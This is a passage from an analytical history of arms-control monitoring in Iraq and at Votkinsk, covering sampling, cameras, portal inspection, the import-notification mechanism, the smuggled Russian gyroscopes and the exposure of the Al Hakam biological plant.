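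According to the United Nations report of April 1995, the samplers needed modifications to make them more reliable, and UNSCOM gave its chemical team portable ones in the meantime. UNSCOM later experimented with an infrared instrument that identified the mixture of gases a plant gave off. It hoped to use these profiles to detect changes in a plant's work without entering the site.

Water can carry evidence much further. IAEA teams sampled Iraq's rivers and other surface water from Zakho, near the Turkish border, to around Basra in the far south. A river collects material from a wide area, so a few sampling points can cover much of a country, but a positive result shows only roughly where the material came from. A clean sample is weak evidence that no plant exists, since a carefully run plant may release very little.

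Plutonium and spent reactor fuel emit neutrons and gamma rays that can penetrate the wall of a container, so a detector beside a doorway can register such material as it passes. Shielding weakens the signal, so monitoring systems usually combine the detector with a camera or a seal.

An enrichment monitor measures the proportion of uranium-235 in uranium gas flowing through a pipe. It counts gamma rays of an energy characteristic of uranium-235 and combines the count with the gas's pressure and temperature, which indicate how much uranium is in the pipe. Inspectors can use the results to show, hour by hour, that one plant has stayed below an agreed limit, but the monitor gives no information about other plants.

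### Overhead imagery

UNSCOM got aerial photographs from an American U-2 at high altitude, a French Mirage IV at medium altitude from 1998, and its own helicopters. By April 1995 the U-2 had flown 243 missions and the helicopter team 550. Analysts compared new photographs with old ones to find construction or other changes at listed sites, and inspectors used the photographs to draw site plans before a visit.

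The U-2 could fly for about 12 hours and stay over a site while inspectors were inside, whereas the Mirage could manage only 40 minutes. Helicopters took close, detailed pictures, but UNSCOM did not send them to a suspected new site before an inspection because their arrival would have warned Iraq. Iraq also insisted on being told the boundaries of a helicopter's flight area about 12 hours in advance. Several times it kept helicopters away from places it called sensitive, sometimes by threatening to shoot them down.

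UNSCOM had no aircraft that could photograph Iraq at night. Even in daylight, a photograph from above shows only buildings, vehicles and earthworks, and analysts have to guess what happens under the roof. Imagery is therefore more likely to reveal an activity that needs new construction than one that a state puts into an old building.

### Keeping the equipment working

The remote monitoring system in Iraq ran for more than four years, but keeping it running took a lot of work. Weather and other local conditions degraded the radio links, and some sites had no usable link. By 1999 UNSCOM feared that manufacturers would stop repairing or replacing components except at considerable cost. Its list of needed upgrades included cameras, power supplies, communications, image storage and sensors, and it wanted to replace them as one system rather than piece by piece.

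UNSCOM estimated that upgrading its system would cost $4 million to $5 million, plus about $900,000 a year. One operator and five technicians kept the existing system running in the field. Governments had supplied the equipment free of charge and maintained it, so UNSCOM could have been left without spare parts if a few of them had withdrawn their support. The IAEA had also had trouble finding parts for its older analogue cameras in the early 1990s. It began developing digital systems, many of which could run on batteries during a power failure.

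### Why a gap in the record matters

Repairing a failed camera does not recover what it missed. For example, if a camera fails for 60 days while watching a machine that can shape two combustion chambers a day, the machine could make up to 120 chambers that nobody records. Inspectors could still return to find the machine in its usual place with its tag intact. Every later estimate of Iraq's missile stock would have to allow for that possible extra production, even if the camera worked perfectly from then on.

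Such a loss of continuity of knowledge is easier to repair at a sealed store than at a factory. If a seal fails, inspectors can open the store, count and measure the contents to find out whether anything is missing, and seal it again. At a factory, inspectors need to know what people made and took away, which they cannot learn by counting what remains.

Inspectors can narrow the range with indirect evidence. They can compare the factory's metal purchases with its output, study electricity use and work orders, and interview staff separately. If the factory had metal for only 40 chambers, at most 40 could be missing, rather than 120. But most of this evidence comes from records that the monitored state keeps, so its value depends on how far inspectors trust those records. The IAEA faced the same difficulty after Iran had the agency's cameras taken down in 2022.

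UNSCOM had to build its baseline for biological monitoring under such conditions. Iraq's declarations contradicted one another, and Iraq moved equipment between inspections without reporting it, so successive teams recorded different inventories. By late 1994 UNSCOM still had no firm baseline against which to measure change.

In December 1994 UNSCOM began what it called interim monitoring. It stationed a team in Baghdad and audited ten important sites where the data disagreed most. Inspectors compiled a full inventory of dual-use equipment, examined the records of the organisations that imported and maintained it, and interviewed staff about the old military programme. Interim teams made 51 visits to 20 sites, and regular biological monitoring followed in April 1995. UNSCOM could use this approach at only a few sites, because it had to find out for itself what Iraq should have declared.

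Baselines also go out of date even when every camera works. Iraq's engineers became more skilled, and Iraq tended to understate their abilities. UNSCOM carried out new baseline inspections of missile production equipment at the end of 1997 and of the solid-propellant industry in mid-1998, and thought more were needed.

### The factory gate at Votkinsk

Monitoring a factory's exits avoids some of these problems, because inspectors need to know only what comes out. The United States and the Soviet Union tried this under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles, including the Soviet SS-20, but allowed the SS-25, an intercontinental missile. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25.

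The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains why the Americans wanted to watch the plant's gate. The SS-20 and SS-25 missiles had physically similar first stages, and they left the plant in canisters of similar size and weight, inside similar railcars. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres, so an inspector at the gate had to detect a 20-centimetre difference inside a closed canister in a railcar.

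The treaty allowed each side to keep up to 30 inspectors outside one plant, day and night, for up to 13 years. They could watch the exits and patrol the fence but could not go in. For reciprocity, the Soviet Union got the same right at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. The first teams, 24 Americans and 21 Soviets, arrived on 2 July 1988.

Both teams started with simple methods. Between 400 and 500 vehicles a week entered or left the Magna plant. The United States had to declare any departing vehicle large enough to carry the first stage of a Pershing II, and Soviet inspectors checked the cargo with a tape measure and a fixed rod. At first they looked for anything longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres. The two governments reduced the minimum length to 3.25 metres in December 1989.

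At Votkinsk the Americans installed traffic lights, gates, closed-circuit television and infrared devices that measured the outline of passing vehicles. A private contractor, the Hughes Technical Services Company, provided 23 of the staff, including engineers, linguists, physician assistants and cooks. They worked alongside a small group of military officers. In a letter reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, a nurse who joined them in 1991 recalled 12-hour shifts watching the traffic. The staff lived on about 2.5 acres and had to ask a day ahead for permission to leave.

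Measuring the outside of a railcar could show only that it was large enough to hold a banned missile. To look inside, the Americans planned to use CargoScan, a very large X-ray machine meant to check every missile by measuring the length and diameter of its second stage. They also had the right to have a canister opened eight times a year. If 80 missiles left in a year (an invented figure) and inspectors chose eight canisters at random, they would have a 10 per cent chance of catching a single disguised SS-20. If 20 of the 80 were SS-20s, the chance would be about 91 per cent, so the openings could deter large-scale cheating.

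CargoScan took a long time to set up. Soviet officials had to approve its technical documents, Soviet engineers had to put up the building, and the two governments had to agree on procedures, which they did in a memorandum of December 1989. The Americans finished installing the machine in January 1990 and declared it ready. In late February Soviet officials raised objections about X-ray safety, operating procedures and the storage of the magnetic tapes.

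On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, asked to scan it, but the Soviet side refused. By agreement, the railcar went into a building in the American compound, where inspectors watched it constantly while the two governments discussed the problem. On 9 March the plant's officials announced that they were removing the railcar. Peterson had it photographed and asked the Soviet side to open the canister, which they did. Later that day two more missiles left after only manual measurements, despite American protests.

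The US secretary of state, James Baker, complained to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. The Los Angeles Times (1990) described the protest as probably the highest-level complaint about the treaty up to then, although it arose from a narrow technical dispute. Experts from both countries spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what CargoScan could do. The machine was working by the end of March. Lifflander (2015) calls the episode, which became known as the "Votkinsk missile crisis", a rare low point in carrying out the treaty.

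The episode shows how much an instrument depends on the consent of the side it monitors. For almost 21 months the Americans operated their post without the machine they considered essential. During the dispute, opening a canister settled the question for one missile, but the inspectors had no equivalent evidence about the other two. But because they were at the gate, they knew at once that the missiles had left unscanned, and their government could protest within days.

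Gate monitoring covers only products too large to leave in an ordinary vehicle, so it would not work for the output of a data centre. The inspectors at Votkinsk also learned nothing about work inside the plant, or about missiles the Soviet Union might have assembled elsewhere. Each side had to use other inspections and its own satellites to address those possibilities.

The treaty had no end date, but the right to monitor the gates did. That right would have ended early if, after the second year, the Soviet Union had gone 12 months without assembling a missile that resembled a banned one. The Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed* gives midnight on 31 May 2001 as the end of the monitoring. The Russian inspectors then left Magna, but the Association reported that an American team stayed at Votkinsk because START, a later treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, also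 allowed monitoring there.

### Instruments and inspectors

UNSCOM called its resident inspectors the "centerpiece" of the system and considered them its most flexible tool. Inspectors can pursue something unexpected, while an instrument collects only the evidence it was designed to collect, in the place where it was installed. In early 1996 inspectors in Iraq went to a site that was not on UNSCOM's missile list and found an undeclared pilot plant for ammonium perchlorate, an ingredient of solid rocket propellant. UNSCOM's missile cameras were all at listed sites, so none could have recorded it.

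Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, develops monitoring equipment, yet its paper *Lessons from UNSCOM and IAEA regarding remote monitoring and air sampling* (1996) also warns that such equipment cannot guarantee the absence of prohibited work or replace competent, trained inspectors. The paper gives a more positive assessment of what the equipment can do for openness and confidence between states.

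Inspectors have weaknesses that cameras do not. The resident missile team had five to seven technical inspectors, who made about 350 inspections a year, or four or five per site if spread evenly over the roughly 80 listed sites. UNSCOM admitted that it could not rely on this system to detect design work or the building of a few prototypes, even at listed sites, because staff could remove the evidence before a team arrived. Larger production leaves more evidence to remove, and UNSCOM thought it had a fair chance of detecting such production over time.

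Long travel times gave Iraq further warning. The chemical team needed five or six hours to reach sites in the north and south, and about two months to visit all 166 sites on its list. UNSCOM considered opening branch offices in Mosul and Basra, which would have put almost every listed site within two hours' travel.

Most inspectors also left soon after they had learned the job. Governments usually lent chemical experts for three months, and an average inspector took about two months to become familiar with Iraq's chemical industry. The missile teams' expertise was declining to a level that UNSCOM thought could endanger its work. UNSCOM wanted to employ some inspectors for two or three years and train them properly.

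UNSCOM estimated that a future monitoring system would need over $50 million a year for staff, including aircrew and administrators, compared with $900,000 a year to run improved cameras and sensors. The instruments would not have reduced the number of people needed, since inspectors had to change the samplers' magazines, review the tapes and visit a site when a picture looked wrong. UNSCOM planned to install better cameras at missile sites but still expected to more than double the resident missile team.

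## How does import monitoring reveal a revived programme?

Cameras and resident inspectors can monitor equipment a state already has. A government restarting a weapons programme usually needs things it cannot make, and buying them abroad leaves records with manufacturers, banks and shippers outside its control. According to UNMOVIC's *Iraq's Procurement Activities*, more than 200 foreign suppliers had provided critical technology, equipment or materials for Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes by 1990. About 80 branches of foreign banks took part in the transactions. Iraq imported about 95 per cent of the precursor chemicals for its chemical weapons.

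Exporting countries had tried to control this trade themselves. From 1984 several governments required licences for exports of precursors, and later extended the controls to biological equipment and missile technology. The controls left Iraq short of precursors and blocked its attempts to buy large fermenters, but Iraq found brokers and switched to suppliers in countries without controls. A licence also depended on an end-user certificate, a document naming the buyer and the purpose of the goods. Exporting governments could not check the certificate against what happened inside an Iraqi factory, as UN inspectors could after 1991.

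### How the mechanism worked

Resolution 1051 combined trade records with the inspectors' rights of access. The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 7 December 1995* (1995) contains the detailed rules, which began with lists of dual-use items and technologies. Exporting governments had to report only the items the lists specifically identified. Iraq also had to report anything in the lists' more general categories.

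Iraq was supposed to send a form to the Baghdad monitoring centre as early as possible in a purchase, naming the supplier, the item, the end user and the expected shipping date. The centre passed the form to a joint unit of UNSCOM and IAEA staff at UN headquarters in New York, which gave the transaction a unique number. Iraq had to give that number to the supplier, and the supplier's government then sent the joint unit its own notification before the goods left. The number let staff match the two forms even if Iraq and the supplier had described the same machine differently.

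According to UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1996), each side also had to report a second time, the exporting government to confirm that the goods had left and Iraq to declare that they had arrived. Inspectors could then examine and tag them. Copies of the paperwork had to travel with each item from the border to the place of use, where inspectors added the item to the site's protocol and checked how Iraq was using it. If Iraq re-exported the item, it had to report that too.

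UNSCOM and the IAEA could arrive unannounced at any point of entry and order Iraq to hold a consignment unopened until they had inspected it. The designers did not expect inspectors to open every crate. Because goods might leave the supplier's country with a false destination and change course on the way, governments had to tell the joint unit if they learned that goods passing through their territory were now bound for Iraq.

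### What a mismatch can reveal

The joint unit could learn more from two notifications than from one because Iraq did not control what the exporting government reported.

| Iraq's notification | Exporter's notification | Possible meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, and the details agree | Ordinary trade, which inspectors can check on arrival |
| Yes | No | The sale fell through, the government refused it, or the exporter failed to report it |
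| No | Yes | Iraq may be hiding an import |
| No | No | Either no trade or concealment by both sides |

An export that a government refuses can be useful evidence because it shows what Iraq was trying to buy. If Iraq imported far more of a chemical than its civilian industry could use, UNSCOM could ask where the rest had gone, even if both sides had filled in every form correctly.

Most mismatches would be innocent. In a hypothetical year with 1,000 transactions, clerical mistakes might cause 20 mismatches and concealment another five. Inspectors would then have 25 cases to pursue instead of 1,000, and would settle most of them by calling the exporter and visiting the supposed end user.

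The system could also make Iraq more honest, because Iraq did not know which purchases the UN already knew about. Suppose each exporting government has a 30 per cent chance of reporting a sale that Iraq has left out. Iraq might risk hiding one purchase, but if it hid ten and the governments reported independently, the chance that at least one government would expose it is about 97 per cent. UNMOVIC saw this effect in its work on Iraq's old programmes. Iraqi officials were unsure what foreign governments had told the inspectors, so they often named suppliers the inspectors had never heard of.

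That calculation fails if Iraq can choose suppliers whose governments will not report, and a violator would look for such suppliers. If a smuggler also deceives the exporting government, both notifications will be missing and the joint unit will have nothing to match.

Importing an item into Iraq without reporting it was itself a violation, so an inspector who found one did not have to prove what it was for. The rules also created a strong presumption that Iraq had bought the item for prohibited purposes, which allowed UNSCOM or the IAEA to dispose of it.

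### Information, licences and sanctions

The joint unit received notifications of sales to Iraq but could not veto most dual-use goods. Certain prohibited items were an exception and needed prior consent. Each exporting government decided for itself whether to require a licence. If Iraq seemed to be buying too much of something, the joint unit could tell Iraq to stop and recommend that other states make no new contracts.

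The mechanism was also separate from sanctions. In Resolution 1051, the UN Security Council left decisions on sales of listed items to its sanctions committee, which had controlled trade with Iraq since 1990. The mechanism was meant to become the main safeguard once the Council had eased sanctions, so that Iraq could buy civilian goods freely while inspectors tracked the sensitive ones.

The Council never eased sanctions in that way, and the mechanism never handled normal trade. The United Nations' *Security Council Approves Export/Import Monitoring Mechanism* (1996) quotes the American delegate on the "low volume of current imports". Germany's delegate expected the mechanism to have its full effect only after sanctions were lifted. Trade grew under the Oil-for-Food programme, which allowed Iraq to sell oil and buy humanitarian goods. But the inspectors left in December 1998, and when the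 Council ended most trade restrictions in 2003, Iraq no longer had a working inspection system to go with the notifications. Nobody knows how well the joint unit would have coped with an open economy's imports.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran required advance approval for certain imports. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, a state that wanted to sell Iran listed nuclear or dual-use items generally had to submit a proposal to the Council. A working group drawn from the parties to the agreement, including Iran, reviewed each proposal. If the group recommended approval, the sale could go ahead unless the Council voted within five working days to reject the recommendation.

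Governments submitted only a few dozen proposals to this procurement channel, and most won approval. Many banks and companies were already wary of trading with Iran before the United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. After that, even a seller with UN approval risked losing American business and might not find a bank to take the payment. France, Germany and Britain triggered the return of UN sanctions in September 2025, which ended the channel, although Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as illegal.

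A permission system can stop a sale before the goods leave, which the Iraqi mechanism generally could not. But both systems were informative only when there was a lot of lawful trade. If Iran could hardly buy a valve legally, an attempt to buy one through a broker might come from a weapons programme or from a chemical plant that had run out of valves.

### The gyroscopes in the Tigris

Iraq's best-known illegal import of the period was a consignment of missile guidance parts. Guidance systems use gyroscopes, which sense changes in a missile's orientation, and accelerometers, which measure its acceleration, to calculate where the missile is heading. Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's chairman, told the Middle East Quarterly that gyroscopes for missiles with ranges over 150 kilometres were a "bottleneck" for Iraqi industry. Import monitoring ought to target items like these.

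Orlov and Potter reconstructed the purchase in *The Mystery of the Sunken Gyros* (1998), using interviews and previously untapped sources. Wi'am Gharbiya, a Palestinian-Jordanian businessman, first went to Moscow in September 1993 to look for parts for Iraq's Scud missiles. In August 1994 the director of an Iraqi missile centre agreed in a secret protocol to pay him $3.9 million for guidance instruments and other missile technology. Gharbiya found the instruments at an institute in Sergeyev Posad, near Moscow, that was dismantling submarine-launched missiles under an arms-control treaty. Soviet engineers had designed those missiles to carry nuclear warheads more than 4,000 miles.

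The institute sold the parts to a Russian front company, so the first sale was domestic and export controls did not apply. A second company handled the customs forms, which described the parts as "micromotors". The parts then flew to Amman as ordinary air freight on Royal Jordanian Airlines. Gharbiya had promised the sellers $120,000, but *800 Russian Gyroscopes to Iraq* (Orlov, 1998) reports that they received none of it.

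The first instruments reached Baghdad by late July 1995. On 8 August Hussein Kamel, who had directed Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. A week later the director of the missile centre had some or all of the parts in Baghdad thrown into the Tigris. UNSCOM learned of the purchases at about this time. On 10 November, acting on an intelligence tip, Jordan seized 240 gyroscopes and accelerometers awaiting shipment to Iraq. The Los Angeles Times' *Missile Parts Bound for Iraq Are Seized* attributed the tip to American intelligence, while other accounts credit Israel. In December Iraqi divers directed by UNSCOM recovered more than 200 further parts from the river.

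The notification system played no part in the discovery because it did not yet exist when Jordan made the seizure, more than four months before the Council approved Resolution 1051. UNSCOM and the IAEA had submitted their proposal for the system in February 1995. According to UNSCOM, the sanctions committee approved it on 20 July, but a request then delayed its transmission to the Council. The first gyroscopes were arriving in Baghdad as the committee finished its work.

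The system would probably not have caught the shipment even if it had been running. Iraq was unlikely to report a prohibited purchase, and the Russian customs forms gave neither the true nature of the goods nor their final destination, so the joint unit would have received no notification from either country. Jordan would have had a duty to report the consignment once it learned where the goods were going, but someone would first have had to tell it.

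The mechanism's rules might have been more useful after the seizure. In December 1995 Iraq publicly denied buying such parts, but when an UNSCOM team arrived in January, Iraq admitted the purchase and handed over the results of two official investigations. An Iraqi official claimed he had destroyed the parts in August and had twice told his government about them. Iraq maintained that everything it had bought was for permitted missiles, though its own investigators had classed these parts as prohibited. A clear duty to report imports in advance would have made it a violation not to declare the parts, whatever missile Iraq intended them for.

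By Orlov and Potter's count, 480 gyroscopes and accelerometers reached Amman. Jordan seized 240 and the divers recovered 59, leaving about 180 missing, enough for some 30 guidance systems. The count is uncertain because the people involved described the goods inconsistently. A few months before his article with Potter, Orlov wrote that Iraq had bought 800 gyroscopes. In the article, 800 is the approximate number of components of all kinds, and 240 of them were gyroscopes.

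It is also unclear how much the parts would have helped Iraq. In one version Orlov heard, Kamel complained that the samples were much more advanced than the Scud gyroscopes he wanted. To use the samples, Iraq would have needed a mounting platform, technical documents and expert help. But the same Iraqi buyers were looking for that help. In November 1994 an Iraqi delegation signed dozens of preliminary agreements with Russian missile companies for engines, designs, manufacturing equipment and training. The case is therefore better evidence that Iraq was still trying to build long-range missiles than that it was close to succeeding.

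### Following old purchases

Investigators had more success reconstructing purchases that Iraq had already made. Even where Iraq had destroyed its own files, copies or traces survived in ministries, banks and foreign companies. Shipping marks on crates often included a code for the end user, and bank accounts and letters of credit contained codes for the organisation that was paying. Inspectors interviewed everyone from senior managers to the truck drivers who had delivered the goods.

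The most important result concerned biological weapons. Inspectors found the original packaging of some bacterial growth medium, the nutrient in which microbes multiply, and traced it to the supplier, who told them which types Iraq had bought and how much of each. UNSCOM used these figures to press Iraq until it disclosed parts of its offensive biological programme in 1995. For chemical weapons, suppliers' records helped inspectors identify dozens of pieces of undeclared production equipment.

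This was disarmament work, so a record from 1988 could still expose a lie in 1995. To stop a revived programme, monitors need this kind of information before the factory starts work, and foreign governments were often slow to supply it. UNSCOM's *Disarmament* (1999) notes that almost eight years after the war, several governments had still not answered the commission's questions about Iraq's old purchases.

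### Ways around the system

Iraq had learned most methods of evasion before UN monitoring began. It ordered chemical-weapons equipment in the name of its oil industry, and laboratory supplies for biological weapons through the ministries of agriculture and health. Brokers bought goods for trading companies in third countries and had them shipped several times before an Iraqi haulier collected them from a neighbouring state. Iraq acquired more than a thousand tonnes of precursors this way. Each additional broker and bank account raised the price, but Iraq could afford it with its oil money.

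Inspectors met a newer version of this between 1996 and 1998. Several times they found dual-use goods at Iraqi plants that had not been reported under the mechanism. Iraq said the plants had bought the goods on the "local market", meaning from private Iraqi traders who had imported them. This may have been true, since private trade was growing, but a state could use such traders as front companies and deny knowing what they imported. The checks at the place of use were valuable here because they let inspectors find goods that were missing from the import reports.

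A buyer can also stay just below the lists' technical limits. If exporters must report fermenters of 100 litres or more (an invented threshold), a state can order several 90-litre ones. Iraq still had to report such equipment if it fell within a general category, but the exporter did not, so the second notification that made concealment risky would be missing. Listing more items would narrow this gap but also require more paperwork for harmless trade.

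A correctly notified import can still be put to harmful use. Iraq's biological weapons programme took most of its production equipment from civilian institutes that had bought it for legitimate work. Import records would have shown an ordinary purchase, and only later visits could have revealed that the equipment had moved. Iraq had also bought more of some goods than it needed before 1991 because it expected tighter controls, so a programme could draw on old stock for years without importing anything.

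A country can import knowledge as well as equipment. The Iraqi delegation in Moscow wanted design calculations and training as well as engines, and Iraq had earlier tried to gain technology by buying foreign companies. The mechanism required notification of listed technologies, but inspectors cannot tag what engineers learn in training. Once the engineers can make a part themselves, there are no more imports of that part to detect.

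Lists also need revision as technology changes. The Council allowed amendments after consultation with interested states. UNSCOM last revised the general monitoring lists in 1995, and the more detailed lists for exporters did not change after 2001. Such infrequent revision may have been adequate for Iraq, which was rebuilding a known set of industries under sanctions. It would be riskier with a state that was developing methods its suppliers had not seen.

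Each of these methods is easier when a supplier's government is unwilling to help the monitors. Orlov and Potter found that Russia had ignored UNSCOM's requests for information about the gyroscopes. Russian prosecutors closed their case in February 1998 without recommending charges, partly on the ground that the institute had sold the instruments as scrap metal. Russia had voted for Resolution 1051, but until November 1997 it had no regulation making it an offence to break the UN embargo on Iraq. The Council could oblige Russia to report exports, but it relied on Russian officials to discover them.

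### UNMOVIC's verdict

UNMOVIC nevertheless judged the mechanism a success, calling it an example of "the efficient functioning of trade regulations". It thought that notifications and inspections together gave sufficient confidence that Iraq was not misusing the goods. From 1996 to 1998 it found no evidence that Iraq had tried to use any declared import in a prohibited programme.

That finding is narrower than the verdict suggests. A government planning to misuse an item has good reason not to declare it, so clean results for declared imports provide little evidence about undeclared ones. UNMOVIC was also assessing a system it had inherited and helped to run, and the assessment covered less than three years, during which sanctions kept trade well below normal. The evidence does support the more limited claim that the mechanism gave inspectors a current record of lawful imports, which made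 it easier to recognise goods that should not have been there.

UNMOVIC accepted that the system became less effective without inspectors. While the inspectors were away from 1999 to 2002, exporting governments kept sending notifications, but Iraq rebuilt its purchasing network and imported missile parts. Iraq also kept filling in its own notification forms but did not hand them over until shortly before inspections resumed in November 2002, when the oldest were more than three years out of date.

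## Did standing monitoring work in Iraq?

The Security Council approved the monitoring plans in October 1991, and the invasion of Iraq began in March 2003. Monitoring operated for only about four years and eight months of the almost eleven and a half years in between. During the rest, Iraq was refusing to accept monitoring, UNSCOM was still setting it up, or the inspectors were out of the country.

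### From refusal to invasion

Iraq called the monitoring plans unlawful and said it was not ready to comply, according to a United Nations chronology of UNSCOM's work. In January 1993 it barred UNSCOM from flying its own aircraft into the country, then relented after France, Britain and the United States bombed sites in southern Iraq. That summer it refused to let UNSCOM put cameras at two missile test stands, but agreed after the Security Council warned of serious consequences. It accepted Resolution 715 on 26 November 1993, more than two years after the Council passed it. Missile monitoring started in August 1994, chemical monitoring in October and regular biological monitoring in April 1995.

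Iraq expected relief from sanctions in return. In autumn 1994 it set a deadline for the Council to lift the oil embargo, threatened to stop cooperating and moved troops towards Kuwait, but backed down. In July 1995 it threatened to end all cooperation unless the Council made progress on sanctions by 31 August. On 8 August Hussein Kamel, the president's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then withdrew its threat and gave the inspectors a large collection of documents it had hidden.

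Disputes over access continued for the next three years. In March 1996 Iraqi officials delayed inspectors at five sites, in one case for 17 hours. In September 1997 inspectors waiting to enter another site filmed people burning documents and tipping ash into a river. Two months later Iraq expelled UNSCOM's American staff, and UNSCOM temporarily withdrew most of the others. In August 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating with disarmament inspections but let monitoring continue until the end of October. UNSCOM's inspectors left for the last time on 16 December 1998, just before American and British air strikes.

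The monitoring system then stood idle for nearly four years. UNMOVIC and the IAEA began inspections in November 2002, while the United States was preparing for war. Their inspectors left on 18 March 2003, the day before the invasion began.

### Sixteen cameras at Al Hakam

By April 1995 UNSCOM had 24 cameras at biological sites, 16 of them at Al Hakam, a plant in the desert 60 kilometres south-west of Baghdad. Al Hakam had been the main factory of Iraq's biological weapons programme, but Iraq said the plant was for making single-cell protein, an animal feed grown from microbes.

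Iraq built Al Hakam between March and December 1988. UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) suggests that Iraq had learned from its main chemical weapons complex, where the presence of foreign builders had exposed the site's purpose. At Al Hakam it used no foreign contractors and ordered equipment in the names of other organisations. The secrecy worked well enough that coalition aircraft did not bomb the plant in 1991 and no government's intelligence directed inspectors to it. Governments referred other suspected biological weapons sites to UNSCOM, but inspectors found no evidence that any of these sites had been part of the programme.

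UNSCOM knew about Al Hakam because Iraq had listed it in May 1991 as a civilian plant. Before the first inspectors came in September, Iraq cleaned the site, removed its records and prepared a cover story. One national laboratory analysed the inspectors' samples and found no biological warfare agents. The inspectors were still suspicious because the plant had air-defence units around it and bunker-like buildings set far apart, Iraq had built it in a hurry, and the feed business made little economic sense. They thought Iraq might have planned it as the next stage of a weapons programme. But its poor containment convinced them that Iraq had not yet made dangerous microbes there, so they made only one limited visit in 1992 and another in 1993.

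The cameras at Al Hakam could show that a fermenter was running but not what was growing in it. They were also installed after Iraq had made its biological agents there, in 1989 and 1990. Later investigators found no sign that Iraq made any at the plant after 1991, so the cameras probably had no illegal production to record. The cameras could still make it riskier for Iraq to return the plant to weapons work.

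The case against Al Hakam came mainly from records of purchases and building plans. The United Nations report of April 1995 gives UNSCOM's reasoning about growth medium. In 1988 an Iraqi purchasing office imported nearly 39 tonnes of it, supposedly for hospital laboratories. Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the order would have lasted them about two centuries, but the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five years. It also came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, whereas hospitals normally buy packs of a kilogram or less because the medium spoils quickly after opening.

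UNSCOM found 22 tonnes of the medium in storage, which left 17 tonnes missing. Iraq claimed that it had sent the missing medium to provincial hospitals, and that rioters had destroyed it all after the war, along with the paperwork. By Iraq's account, none had gone to areas without riots. Iraq showed UNSCOM documents to support its story, but later admitted that it had "recreated" them.

Al Hakam's design raised further doubts. Its animal house had high-efficiency filters on the incoming and outgoing air, which would suit experiments with infectious agents but were unnecessary for testing feed. A supplier said Iraq had ordered a similar system for a laboratory building. Iraq denied this and, when UNSCOM asked for the ventilation plan, said that page was lost. Iraq had also falsified the end-user certificate for one of the plant's fermenters.

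On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme and made agents in bulk at Al Hakam, though it denied putting them in weapons. Kamel defected more than five weeks later, so UNSCOM had exposed the plant's purpose without him, mostly by comparing what Iraq had bought with what it could plausibly have used.

### What Kamel's defection added

After Kamel left, the Iraqi government blamed him for hiding information and handed over the documents, which were on a chicken farm. It also admitted filling 25 missile warheads and 157 aerial bombs with biological agents. It named two more production sites, a vaccine plant at Al Dawrah and an agricultural research centre at Al Fudaliyah.

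UNSCOM already knew both sites. Its inspectors had visited the vaccine plant between 1991 and 1995 and recognised that it could make biological agents. They concluded that it was legitimate because they saw no changes to its original design. They had not sampled its equipment extensively, and they had taken no samples at Al Fudaliyah. In October 1991 chemical weapons inspectors also supervised the destruction of dozens of empty bombs that Iraq had made for biological agents. Some had black stripes and a different internal coating, but the inspectors did not realise what these meant.

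The defection also exposed errors in the missile baseline. Iraq now admitted that it had secretly converted SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles in two projects, G-1 and Al Rafidain, in 1992 and 1993. It had also kept flow-forming machines, vacuum furnaces and other equipment from its earlier attempt to build long-range engines, the kinds of machine that UNSCOM's missile monitoring was meant to track. Yet in April 1995 UNSCOM had told the Council that it believed it was monitoring all the physical assets that it should be. It warned in the same report that its biological monitoring might be incomplete. The biological baseline did have serious gaps, but UNSCOM had not recognised that the missile baseline had them too.

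The chemical baseline was no better. In early 1995 Iraq declared that it had made 260 kilograms of the nerve agent VX. It later admitted to 3.9 tonnes, 15 times as much. According to the United Nations letter of January 1999, Iraq had also removed 197 pieces of glass equipment from its main chemical weapons plant before inspectors arrived in 1991. Iraq moved the equipment around Baghdad in shipping containers until 1996, more than a year after chemical monitoring had begun.

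In April 1995 UNSCOM credited Iraq with cooperating fully in setting up and operating the monitoring system. Iraq could cooperate at declared sites without exposing the equipment and documents it was hiding elsewhere. So a monitored state's cooperation with resident inspectors is weak evidence that its declarations are complete.

UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in May and June 1996. Samples from the plant's disposal sites that year contained elevated levels of anthrax spores.

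### The ammonium perchlorate plant

Monitoring Iraq's missile industry took a lot of work. The resident team made 178 inspections in about six months up to April 1995, a rate similar to the later figure of about 350 a year. From 1994 to the end of 1998, UNSCOM also sent more than 40 visiting teams for missile monitoring. Iraq's half-yearly missile declarations were about 1,000 pages long. Six officers in New York analysed them, planned inspections and also handled missile disarmament.

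UNSCOM sent some of its missile inspectors to sites that were not on its monitoring list, choosing places that seemed capable of prohibited work or about which it had received information. In early 1996, these inspections found a pilot plant for ammonium perchlorate that Iraq had started developing in 1995 without telling UNSCOM. The inspectors therefore found it within about a year, before Iraq had built a full-scale version. In late 1997, Iraq notified UNSCOM that it had begun building one.

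A working perchlorate plant would have helped Iraq make solid-fuelled missiles without importing the chemical, so import checks would have revealed less about its missile programme. The discovery therefore gave UNSCOM useful warning. However, the Council allowed Iraq to make solid-fuelled missiles with ranges up to 150 kilometres, so Iraq's offence was failing to declare the plant. Iraq may have hidden it less carefully than it would have hidden a factory for banned weapons. A single discovery also cannot show how likely inspectors were to find such sites without knowing how many they missed.

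### The two-track assumption and reinforced monitoring

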